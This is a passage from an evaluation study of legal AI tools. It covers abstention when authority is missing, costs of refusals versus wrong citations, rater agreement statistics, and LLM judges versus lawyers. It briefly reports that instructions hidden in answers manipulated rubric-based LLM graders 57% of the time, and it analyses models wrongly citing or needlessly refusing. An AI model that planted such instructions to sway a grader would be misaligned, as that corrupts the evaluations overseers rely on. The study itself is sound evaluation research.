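| The deadline depends on the place, the lease, the date of notice and the court, so the tool asks for the location and date and offers to explain how to request repairs | 4 | It says what it can and asks for what it needs |

In the pilot, the reply that invents a deadline and the refusal both fail on how they respond, and only the last reply passes. The ordinal scale rates the two failures differently. A tenant who relies on an invented deadline may stop looking for the real one, but one who is refused an answer at least knows that the question is still open.

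Raters could reasonably disagree with two of these grades. The last reply does not warn that the time limit may already be running, so a strict rater could give it a 3. The refusal gets a 2 on the assumption that the tenant can get help elsewhere. It might deserve a 1 if the tenant can't and misses the deadline as a result.

### Recognising that the authority is missing

A system can abstain at the right time only if it can detect that its search has failed. A simple method is to decline when the best passage is not similar enough to the question. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a system for tax documents that works this way. The rule takes little compute, is easy to inspect, and catches questions on subjects outside the collection. But it can miss searches that return the wrong law on the right subject, such as a neighbouring state's deposit statute.

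*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) creates test data for this harder case from the 100 Victorian criminal-law questions by Butler and Butler. Half of the test contexts contain the passage that supports the answer and nine distracting passages. The other half contain ten distracting passages, with the supporting passage and everything else on the same topic removed. Some distractors came from keyword or embedding searches, so they could closely resemble the question.

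Four language models answered every question in six such contexts, giving 2,400 replies. The evaluators preferred any abstention to any attempt at an answer when the supporting passage was missing, but preferred an attempt when it was present, so a model cannot do well by always refusing.

This rule is clear but stricter than the six acts. Graders must count a reply that explains the general procedure and declines only the unsupported conclusion as either an attempt or an abstention. When the passage is missing, a correct answer from the model's training scores lower than "the context is insufficient". That suits a tool meant to rely only on its sources, but it penalises some answers that would have helped the user.

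Franzone and colleagues designed the data for reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. On a general benchmark of this kind, most models not yet trained on comparisons between replies did only slightly better than chance, partly because they favoured short replies. Training on these comparisons improved them, most of all in preferring a refusal when the evidence was insufficient. Language models may therefore fail to decline when they should partly because of what developers reward.

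### The CaseHOLD experiment

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured how often models choose an authority when none of the options is right. The test uses CaseHOLD, a dataset of excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case, but the statement of that case's holding is missing. The model has to pick the missing statement from five options.

In 1,670 of the 5,314 test items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Every item also had a sixth option saying that none of the listed holdings was right. This option was correct only in the altered items.

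Six of the ten models were ordinary generative models. The other four were decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows both types of failure.

| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
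| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The generative models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the altered items, where the right holding was missing. Jev was the most cautious model, but it also abstained on about a quarter of the items that had a right answer. Accuracy in the standard task did not predict caution: pplx-decider and Gemini were almost equally accurate, at 88%, but pplx-decider chose a wrong holding much more often in the altered items.

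Asking a model how sure it is may not help much in deciding when it should decline. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence averaged 91% when it picked a holding although none was right. Decision models give a firm more control, since it can choose how high the probability of "none" must be before the system abstains.

The results do not show how the strongest models or commercial research tools would perform. All ten models were inexpensive, at about 1 to 66 cents per 1,000 questions, and most of the generative ones ran at a low reasoning setting. The task was also multiple choice, without retrieval. A research tool can search again when its first results look weak, but it has no "none of these" option to choose. A replaced holding is also only one kind of missing authority, since a case may instead be overruled or come from the wrong jurisdiction.

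### When caution is worth its cost

To compare models that fail in different ways, Demir divides the outcomes into correct answers, wrong citations and unnecessary reviews. A review is unnecessary if the system sends an item to a person although the right holding was there. The cost of a system is:

Cost = k × wrong citations + reviews

Here k is how many unnecessary reviews are as bad as one wrong citation. Wrong citations include wrong choices in the items that had a right answer, so the first column of percentages in the table above is not enough to calculate them. The published accuracy and abstention rates give these results per 1,000 items:

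| Model | Correct | Wrong citations | Unnecessary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 639 | 181 | 180 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 784 | 187 | 29 |

If the two errors are equally bad (k = 1), Jev costs 361 and Gemini 216. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad, the costs are 1,990 and 1,899, so Gemini is still better. The two are equal when the extra reviews that Jev causes balance the wrong citations it avoids:

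k = (180 − 29) / (187 − 181) ≈ 25

Jev was the most cautious model in the test, yet it is preferable to Gemini only if a wrong citation is more than about 25 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Per 1,000 items, Jev made about 24 fewer wrong citations than Gemini where the right holding was missing, but about 18 more where it was present. Overall, Jev made only about six fewer wrong citations, a difference so small that it could disappear in another sample.

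The crossover also depends on how often the authority is missing, which was 31% of the time in this experiment. If each model's error rates stayed the same for items with and without the authority, Gemini would make fewer wrong citations than Jev whenever that share fell below about 26%, and no value of k would favour Jev. A firm therefore needs to estimate how often its own searches miss the authority before it can use these results.

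Combining models gave a clearer gain. In one arrangement, the system accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chose the same option, and otherwise sent the item to a person. On the 70% of items that Demir kept for this comparison, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second check is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review, (12.7 − 3.0) / (18.4 − 9.4), and few lawyers would dispute that it is.

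Demir knows of no empirical estimate of k for legal research and argues that the lawyer or firm, not the vendor, should choose the level of caution. That works for a firm that can measure the results and adjust a threshold, but a tenant using a public chatbot can't choose the level of caution.

### Lawyers and people without one

The same reply can be safe for a lawyer and unsafe for someone without one. Taranukhin and Shwartz assume that lawyers know how to use a citator and tell a holding from a passing remark, but don't assume the same of the public. Their model answer to the appeal question tells the user to compute the deadline under another rule, which a lawyer can do in minutes but a person handling the case alone may not know how to begin.

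The two kinds of user also ask different questions. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks use questions in which an expert has already selected and ordered the facts. People without lawyers bury important facts in long accounts or leave them out. They are then more likely to receive a faulty answer and less able to recognise it. In US state courts, about three quarters of civil cases involve at least one party without a lawyer.

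Lou and Shin added typing errors or irrelevant sentences to 100 multiple-choice law exam questions, and the accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. The sample was small and the models are old, so the test supports the claim that these changes lower accuracy but doesn't reliably show by how much. It also did not test missing facts, which matter more for safety. Lou and Shin instead cite general research in which models assumed the missing information 41% of the time without saying so.

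The lawyers who reviewed 40 chatbot transcripts for Escher and colleagues found similar faults. People tend to mention broken bones after a car accident, but the chatbots did not ask about neurological injuries. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, the chatbots suggested tactics such as filing for bankruptcy, whereas a foreclosure lawyer would first have examined their finances and asked whether delaying the sale would help them. A rater who checks only claims and citations could pass these answers.

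Asking for more facts can itself create a danger. A lawyer can leave a client's name out of a query and judge which details the tool needs, but the immigration client may type in an arrest history because the chatbot asked for it. Many law firms avoid the problem by keeping client material off outside services. Demir trained a small model that a firm could run on its own computers, and it nearly matched Jev's accuracy and caution. Individuals rarely have that option. A safety rubric for public tools should therefore credit a request for a fact only if the answer depends on that fact.

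For people without a lawyer, safety also includes being told where to find one. Among the responses that Escher and colleagues collected, 81% recommended outside legal help, but only 61.5% did so firmly. In 22 of the 23 models, recommendations became less common after the first exchange, a decline that a single-question test would miss. Newer models also seemed to recommend lawyers less often, although that trend was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

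A referral to a lawyer helps only if the user can reach one. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a 2022 study in which low-income Americans received no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems. A refusal harms these users more than it harms a lawyer using the system, so the value of k is different for them.

Suppose a claim is worth $5,000, and relying on a wrong authority would lose it and add $1,000 in costs. A lawyer who catches 90% of wrong citations faces an expected loss of $600 from each one. If an unnecessary review takes $50 of the lawyer's time, k is 12. For someone without a lawyer who checks nothing, a wrong citation costs the full $6,000. If that person can get free legal advice after a refusal by spending $100 worth of time and travel, k is 60. But if they would give up the claim after a refusal, the refusal costs $5,000 and k is 1.2.

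Given the error rates from the CaseHOLD experiment, Gemini would be better for the lawyer and for the person with no other source of help, while Jev would be better for the person who can get free advice. So the most cautious tool is not always the safest for people without lawyers.

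## How far human raters and LLM judges agree

Grades for correctness or hallucination mean little if a second qualified rater would have given different ones. In Magesh and colleagues' test of commercial tools, one of three labellers first graded each answer as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. A fourth then regraded 48 answers, sampled from every tool and type of question, using only the written criteria, without seeing the original labels or discussing them with the others. The two sets of labels matched for 41 answers (85.4%), and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77.

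With only 48 answers, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%. Agreement also doesn't show that the labels are correct, since both labellers could overlook the same overruled case.

Lawyers can agree much less when they use a longer scale without detailed criteria. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, where 1 would mean that all the variation came from the essays. Averaging all 17 professors' grades raised the reliability to 0.96, because individual leniency and strictness largely cancel out. In a German mock exam graded from 0 to 18, each script had 15 or 16 graders, and its highest and lowest grades were 6.5 points apart on average.

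An LLM judge's agreement with lawyers needs to be compared with how often lawyers agree with each other. If two lawyers agree on 80% of answers, it makes little sense to require a model to agree with one of them on 95%.

### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement, written pₐ, is the share of answers to which two raters give the same grade. Some matches would occur even if both raters guessed, so most coefficients subtract an estimate of chance agreement, pₑ:

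Coefficient = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate pₑ. In the formulas below, q is the number of categories and πₖ is the share of both raters' combined ratings that fall in category k.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement for unordered categories |
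|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | For each category, multiply the two raters' own shares, then add the results |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Σ πₖ² |
| Gwet's AC1 | Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (q − 1) |

Krippendorff's alpha slightly raises the observed agreement, pₐ, when the sample is small (Gwet, 2015, *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*). Alpha can handle several raters and missing grades, whereas Cohen's kappa compares two raters.

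When the categories are similar in size, the choice of coefficient hardly matters. The Stanford figures of 85.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.77 imply a chance agreement of about 37%, close to the 33% expected with three equal categories. AC1 would be about 0.79 for the same data. In an example by Gwet with four raters and five categories, all the chance-corrected coefficients are between 0.74 and 0.78.

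### When hallucinations are rare

The coefficients diverge when almost all the answers belong in one category. Suppose two lawyers check 100 answers for hallucinations:

| | Lawyer B: clean | Lawyer B: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A: clean | 90 | 4 |
| Lawyer A: hallucinated | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 answers. Each lawyer marks 94 answers clean and 6 hallucinated, so the coefficients are:

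- Kappa: pₑ = 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, so kappa = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. Alpha is also 0.29.
- AC1: pₑ = 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 = (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91.

A reader could call the same grading poor based on kappa or excellent based on AC1. Neither number directly measures how well the lawyers agree on hallucinations. An evaluator can calculate agreement specific to hallucinations by dividing twice the number of shared flags by the total number of flags from both lawyers: 2 × 2 / (6 + 6) = 0.33. When one lawyer flags an answer, the other also flags it only a third of the time. The same calculation for clean answers gives 0.96.

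Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed AC1 because kappa and similar coefficients can be very low even when raters agree on almost every item. In one example, two raters classify 125 people as having or lacking a trait and agree on 118. Scott's pi, a close relative of alpha, is −0.03 for these ratings, while AC1 is 0.94.

Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters guess on some items and classify the rest correctly. A guess between two categories matches the other rater's choice half the time. The rate of guessing can't be observed, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the ratings are split between the categories. The estimate is high when the split is even and falls close to zero as the split becomes lopsided.

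That assumption is doubtful for legal answers. A tool that hallucinates half the time would produce an even split of ratings, even with careful and certain raters. Raters can also be certain and wrong, for example when they pass a citation without opening the case. In Gwet's example, all 118 matches were on people with the trait, and none were on the rare category, people without it. If the rare category were hallucinated answers, the raters would have an AC1 of 0.94 without agreeing on a single hallucination.

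The problem is worse for an LLM judge that marks every answer clean. Suppose it grades 100 answers in which a lawyer finds six hallucinations. The table compares that judge with the two lawyers above and with the software that Das and colleagues used to detect contradicted claims about the GDPR. That software found only one of the seven contradictions.

| Measure | Two lawyers | A judge that passes everything | Software of Das and colleagues |
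|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0 | 0.02 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on the rare category | 0.33 | 0 | 0.04 |

The judge that passes everything scores best of the three on percent agreement and AC1. Kappa correctly shows that this judge is useless and that the software was barely better than chance. But kappa also falls as a category becomes rarer, even if the raters are just as skilled, so two evaluators could report quite different kappas for the same judge if one tested it on an error-prone tool and the other on a reliable one.

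The clearest solution is to publish the full table of matches and mismatches, so that readers can calculate any of these figures. Agreement on hallucinated answers is the most relevant single figure, but it is imprecise when few answers are hallucinated. If lawyer B had flagged one more of the answers that lawyer A flagged, agreement would have risen from 0.33 to 0.46.

### Near misses on an ordinal scale

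On a scale of 1 to 4, a 3 and a 4 are a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 4. Weighted coefficients reflect this by giving partial credit for near misses. Evaluators have to choose how much:

| Distance between the two grades | No weights | Linear | Gwet's ordinal | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

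Gwet recommends quadratic weights for interval data and proposes the ordinal weights for grades that have only an order. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1. Its percent agreement includes the partial credit, and its chance agreement is:

pₑ = T / (q(q − 1)) × Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ)

T is the sum of the weights for all pairs of grades. Without partial credit, T equals q and the formula reduces to the one for AC1.

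Rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the answers. Spearman's coefficient is the correlation between the two raters' rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of answer pairs that the raters order the same way minus the share they order differently. Both range from −1 to 1, and neither depends on whether the raters use the same grades.

Suppose a lawyer gives ten answers a 2, ten a 3 and ten a 4, and an LLM judge grades every answer one point lower. The judge ranks the answers in the same order as the lawyer, even though none of their grades match.

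| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Kappa, no weights | −0.29 |
| AC2, linear weights | 0.24 |
| AC2, quadratic weights | 0.64 |
| Spearman | 1.00 |

This judge could rank tools reliably, and an evaluator who noticed that it grades every answer one point below the lawyer could correct for this by adding a point. Without that correction, it would be poorly suited to deciding whether answers meet a minimum standard, because it would fail some that the lawyer passed. A reader who saw only the quadratic AC2 of 0.64, which looks respectable, could not tell that the judge had misgraded every answer.

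### Bloomberg's six judges

Pradhan and colleagues used these measures to choose an LLM judge at Bloomberg. They compared six models with human raters on how relevant a retrieved passage was to the query. Two of the six were Prometheus models, which are open models that other researchers had trained specifically to evaluate text.

| LLM judge | Exact agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC2, quadratic | Spearman |
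|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

GPT-4o was the best judge on every measure, but its grades differed from the human raters' for 44% of the passages. Its much higher AC2 suggests that most of these differences were small. LLaMA2-70B had the second-highest rank correlation and the lowest exact agreement, so it ordered passages fairly well but gave many of them the wrong grade.

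Pradhan and colleagues conclude that evaluators should use several measures, including AC2 when grades are skewed and rank correlation to compare order. The LLaMA2 result supports using more than one measure. But they would have chosen GPT-4o by any of the measures, so the table does not show that AC2 is better than alpha for selecting a judge.

All six models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges. Pradhan and colleagues also do not report how often their human raters agreed with each other. Without that baseline, readers cannot tell whether 56% exact agreement reflects a weakness of GPT-4o or the normal level of disagreement over relevance.

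The comparison covers only search relevance and reports no agreement figures for hallucination, correctness or safety. This omission matters because their argument for AC2 is based on skewed grades. In their later comparison of two systems, the grades for answer relevance were only mildly skewed (−0.49, where 0 is symmetrical), while the two hallucination measures had skewness values of 3.7 and 5.1. They used GPT-4o to grade hallucinations, the dimension on which a judge can most easily seem reliable without detecting any problems.

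The paper's explanation of AC2 also contains an error. According to an appendix, AC2 is stable because its denominator is proportional to 1 − Σ πₖ². For unordered categories, that is the denominator of alpha, and it shrinks towards zero when one category dominates. In the example with two lawyers, it is 0.113, which gives an alpha of only 0.29. In Gwet's formula, the same quantity is part of the chance agreement, which is subtracted from 1 to get the denominator. The denominator is therefore 0.887, and AC1 is 0.91.

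Pradhan and colleagues are right that AC2 stays high when ratings are skewed, but their explanation is wrong. Following their appendix to calculate AC2 would give a version of alpha. Their AC2 values differ from their alphas for every model, so they probably calculated AC2 correctly, although different weights could also explain the gap.

### LLM judges against lawyers

Newer LLM judges have agreed more closely with lawyers. For their benchmark of US legal research, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three LLM judges decide whether each of 45 model responses to 15 questions met each criterion, 341 decisions in all. The LLM judges agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87% of the criteria (kappa 0.71 to 0.73), while pairs of attorneys agreed with each other on 83% (kappa 0.64).

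The judges agreed with the attorneys' majority vote on 87% of the criteria, about as often as another attorney might have. Nagl points out that a majority vote removes some individual mistakes and so is easier to agree with than a single attorney, which means this result does not show that the judges were better than an attorney. If the attorneys' mistakes were independent and equally frequent, a fourth attorney of the same quality would agree with the majority on about 89% of the criteria. If the disagreements came entirely from ambiguous criteria on which attorneys were in effect guessing, the figure would be 83%.

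Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as their judge because its errors were balanced. It wrongly passed 5.6% of the criteria and wrongly failed 7.0%, so its overall pass rate of 66% was close to the attorneys' 68%. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the attorneys as often as GPT-5.4 did, but it wrongly failed three times as many criteria as it wrongly passed.

The balance matters because a response passes the benchmark only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed about 10% of the criteria that the attorneys considered met. If those errors were independent, a perfect response with nine criteria would pass about 37% of the time (0.897⁹). But GPT-5.4 matched the majority's overall verdict on 87% of the responses. Its errors probably clustered in certain responses, and an error doesn't change the verdict if the response fails another criterion anyway.

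Other legal studies have measured agreement in different ways, so the rows of this table are not comparable. Several of the figures come from Nagl's survey, and the judge's kappa for Chae and colleagues was calculated from their published table.

| Study | Task | Human raters with each other | LLM judges with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drozdov and colleagues | US research questions, yes-or-no criteria | Kappa 0.64 | Kappa 0.71 to 0.73, against the majority |
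| Chae and colleagues | Korean fire-safety questions, right or wrong | Kappa 0.88 | Kappa 0.74 |
| Shi and colleagues | Chinese practice tasks, points | Correlation 0.84 to 0.88, each expert against the mean | Correlation 0.72 to 0.86 |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | Thai bar essays, points | Alpha 0.36 | Correlation 0.52 to 0.76 |

The Korean raters were two of the paper's authors, who had the official answer and the relevant provisions. With these, even people without legal training could agree closely, and the LLM judge did not reach their level of agreement. The Thai examiners had only a general grading regulation and disagreed widely, though their agreement rose to an alpha of 0.75 where the regulation was explicit.

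*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case solutions that Nagl also worked on, allows a fairer comparison. Its LLM judge's grades correlated at 0.76 with the average grade of three blind reviewers. Reliability was 0.63 for a single reviewer and 0.84 for the three-person average. If all reviewers are about equally reliable, a fourth reviewer's grades would correlate at about 0.73 with that average (√(0.63 × 0.84)), so the judge did about as well as another reviewer.

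The judge in *BenGER* agreed less with human reviewers on answers written by language models, which are the kind a research tool produces. Its correlation with reviewers on whether the result was correct was 0.76 for human-written solutions and 0.62 for model-written ones. In a separate test of whether it could replace a randomly chosen reviewer, the judge passed on human-written solutions but failed on model-written ones. That result is tentative because there were only five reviewers. Still, a judge that performs well on student exams may not be reliable for grading a research tool.

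Evidence on hallucination grades is scarcer. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in legal agents, had three qualified Chinese legal experts independently label 2,391 criteria, and reports close agreement among the experts and between them and its LLM judge. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, the main judge's verdicts on individual claims correlated at 0.68 and 0.73 with those of two other models. But when the researchers reviewed samples of 25 claims that the main judge had marked unsupported, only 58% in one test condition and about 40% in the other were hallucinations. Many of the rest were reasonable conclusions worded too differently from the source. A count of unsupported claims would therefore greatly overstate how often the systems hallucinated.

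### What judges need in order to agree with lawyers

Agreement between LLM judges and human graders depends heavily on the reference material the judge receives. Nagl describes a study in which open models graded German criminal-law solutions without a sample solution or marking scheme, and their grades had almost no correlation with the human grades. In another German study, giving GPT-5 both a sample solution and a marking scheme raised its agreement with human graders, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, from 0.31 to 0.60 on criminal-law scripts and from 0.58 to 0.91 on public-law scripts (only 16 scripts). The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with the human graders, so evaluators need to test each model separately.

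According to research that Nagl cites, LLM judges without a reference answer tend to agree with experts only on questions that the judges can answer correctly themselves. This is a serious limitation for legal research. For example, if an LLM judge can't correctly answer that a federal agency gets 60 days to appeal, it could accept an answer that gives 30.

Splitting the grading into small decisions also improves agreement. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), LLM judges agreed more with one another when they checked an answer issue by issue than when they gave it one overall grade. This held even though the prompt for the overall grade included the court's judgment and the same list of issues.

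Raters usually agree more often on yes-or-no decisions than on ordered grades, partly because having fewer options makes chance agreement more likely. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a general benchmark of research reports, agreement between people and LLM judges was about 20 percentage points higher with two grades than with three. If every grade were equally likely, two raters guessing at random would agree half the time with two grades and a third of the time with three, a gap of 17 points.

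An alternative is to ask raters which of two answers is better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising attorneys either scored the answers against a rubric or compared them in pairs. The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for the comparisons and 0.15 for the rubric scores. A single comparison favoured the better answer only about 67% of the time, so the high correlation comes from combining many comparisons.

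Nagl's survey gives two reasons for caution about this result. The prompts changed every aspect of quality at once, which makes an overall comparison easy, and nobody had first checked that the rubrics could separate good answers from bad ones. Comparing pairs helped the LLM judge less than it helped the attorneys. GPT-5.4's rank correlation rose from 0.20 with the rubric to 0.38 with pairs, still far below the attorneys' 0.91. A comparison also shows only which answer is better, so both could be wrong.

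### Known biases

LLM judges can be consistently too strict or too lenient. In the Korean fire-safety test by Chae and colleagues, the judge rejected 15% of the answers that the human raters accepted but accepted only 3% of those they rejected. Its grades would have given the tested model an accuracy of 62%, compared with 72% from the human raters. GPT-4o, the judge in the Polish procurement exam, was too lenient. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's grades for the best and worst of the three judgments differed by only 5 points, while the examiners' grades differed by 29, so subtracting a fixed amount from GPT-4o's grades would not have corrected them.

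In the study of issue-tree rubrics, LLM judges were more lenient than lawyers about whether an answer had identified the right issue, because they accepted concepts that were related but legally different. Retrieval systems make a similar error when they return a passage that resembles the query but does not legally apply to it, so a judge may miss the errors that the system is likely to make.

Research that Nagl cites has found that both LLM judges and human exam graders favour long answers. Drozdov and colleagues found that answer length was the only measure of effort that rose with the pass rate. It is hard to tell whether longer answers cover more of the required points or the judge grades them more leniently. An evaluator could test this by adding irrelevant but accurate text to some answers and checking whether their grades change.

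Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. Both *GPBam* and Pradhan and colleagues cite research showing this tendency. Bloomberg ran this risk when it used GPT-4o to grade a system whose answers were written by GPT-4. In Butler and Butler's test, GPT-5.2 graded its own answers slightly below Gemini's, but this does not rule out bias, since lawyers might have found a wider gap. Using a judge from a different company reduces the risk but does not help if all the models make the same mistake about the law.

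Several LLM judges together can be more reliable than one. *GPBam* cites a study of German exam scripts in which pooling three models raised the weighted kappa with human graders by up to 0.15 over the best single model. Pooling removes errors that differ between models but not errors they share.

Agreement among models can also hide disagreement among lawyers. The three Thai examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points out of 10 to one of the essays that omitted the decisive section of the law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that three LLM judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6, close to the human average of 5.3, although no examiner thought the essay was average. Nagl adds that 22 of the 26 LLM judges in the study graded in or near the majority's range on points the regulation did not cover, and none reproduced the minority view. A firm that shares the strict examiner's view of citations would get no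 warning from such a panel.

An LLM judge's severity can also change when its model is updated, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale in research that Nagl cites. An evaluator who switches to a new version therefore needs to repeat the comparison with lawyers. LLM judges can also be manipulated. In another study that Nagl cites, attacks that hid instructions in the answers succeeded 57% of the time against graders that used rubrics.

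### Grading by hand or by model

Magesh and colleagues rejected automated grading for their test. They argued that adherence to authority matters too much in law to let legal AI tools "check themselves", and that people with legal knowledge had to assess the answers by hand. They accepted that this was slow and expensive.

Their objection is strongest when the judge relies on its own knowledge. The near-zero correlations in the German criminal-law study support it, as does the finding that judges grade best on questions they can already answer. The objection is weaker when the judge receives a lawyer's reference answer and checks specific criteria, because the lawyer has already determined what the law requires and the model only checks whether the answer states it. The judge used by Drozdov and colleagues performed about as well as an attorney at this narrower task.

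Grading by hand would have been impractical for their benchmark. Thirteen models answered 413 questions with about nine criteria each, which required roughly 50,000 grading decisions. At 15 minutes per response, lawyers would have needed more than 1,300 hours. Magesh and colleagues, by comparison, had 808 responses to grade. Bloomberg evaluates thousands of query-document pairs every month, and a developer who changes the search settings may want new grades the same day.

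Lawyers are still needed when an LLM does the judging. Each question in the benchmark took about four attorney-hours to write and review, or more than 1,600 hours in total. An LLM judge saves lawyers' time when the same questions and criteria are reused for each new model. It saves less for a firm that wants to check answers to its own clients' questions, because those questions have no reference answers.

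Evaluators can also combine the two methods by having a model grade everything and lawyers regrade a sample, then using the sample to correct the model's total. In the Korean test, the human raters accepted 98.6% of the answers the judge accepted and 28.5% of those it rejected. If the judge accepted 70% of another system's answers, the corrected estimate would be 0.70 × 98.6% + 0.30 × 28.5%, or about 78%. This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of error on both systems, so each system ideally needs its own sample.

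When hallucinations are rare, a small random sample contains too few to measure how well the judge finds them. If 6% of answers are hallucinated, for example, a sample of 48 will contain about three. The Stanford check avoided this problem because the tools it tested hallucinated often. For a more reliable tool, lawyers could review every answer the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the judge flags 60 of 1,000 answers, and lawyers find four hallucinations in a sample of 200 from the other 940. The judge has then missed an estimated 19 hallucinations, and reviewing only the flagged answers would not have revealed these misses.

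## Comparing systems across several dimensions

A publisher with a usable judge can check whether a new version of its tool gives better answers than the old one. The usual method is to give both versions the same queries and compare their answers to each one, because some legal questions are much harder than others. Suppose the old version gets grades of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 on five queries, and the new version gets 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 on the same five. The new version did one grade better on every query. If the two versions had answered different queries, the new one might have scored higher only because its queries were easier.

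### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

B's lead could still be luck. Evaluators check this with a significance test, which gives a p-value: the probability of a lead at least this large if the two systems were equally good. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. Pradhan and colleagues chose the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction of each difference and its size relative to the others. Here is an invented example with ten queries:

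| Query | System A | System B | B minus A | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | +2 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | none |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | +3 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | none |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | +2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 3 |

The steps follow Shier (2004), in *The Wilcoxon signed rank sum test*:

1. Subtract A's grade from B's for each query.
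2. Drop the queries with no difference, which leaves eight.
3. Rank the differences by size, ignoring the sign. Equal differences share the average of their ranks, so the five differences of one grade, which occupy ranks 1 to 5, each get 3.
4. Add up the ranks for each direction. B's total is 33 and A's is 3.

If the systems were equally good, each of the eight signs would be as likely to favor A as B, and all 256 possible patterns would be equally likely. A's total is 3 or less in only six of them: the one where B wins every time and the five where A wins only once, by one grade. Doubling 6/256 to allow for a lead in either direction gives a p-value of 0.047, just under the threshold.

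With more queries, evaluators usually replace the counting with a normal approximation. For n differences, the expected value of B's total is n(n + 1)/4, and its variance is n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24, minus (t³ − t)/48 for each group of t equal differences. In the example, the expected total is 18 and the variance is 48.4, so B's 33 is 2.16 standard deviations above the expected total and the p-value is 0.031. This differs from the earlier 0.047 because the approximation is rough with only eight differences.

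Dropping ties means the p-value doesn't reflect how often the systems differ. If the evaluator added 90 queries on which A and B got the same grade, the p-value would still be 0.047, although B would be better on only 7 queries in 100.

### Can differences between grades be ranked?

The third step treats a move from 1 to 2 as equal to a move from 3 to 4, and both as smaller than a move from 1 to 3. An ordinal scale guarantees neither. On a pain scale, for example, the step from 4 to 5 may not equal the step from 8 to 9 (*Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*). According to *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales* (2021), the signed-rank test requires an interval scale, but Pradhan and colleagues call it ideal for ordinal data, and Shier also allows it for ordered categories.

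The objection can change the result. If the step from 2 to 3 matters twice as much as the others, because it separates answers a lawyer can use from those they can't, the grades can be relabelled 1, 2, 4 and 5. Their order stays the same, but A's one win now has a rank of 4, and the p-value rises from 0.047 to 0.055, so the difference is no longer significant.

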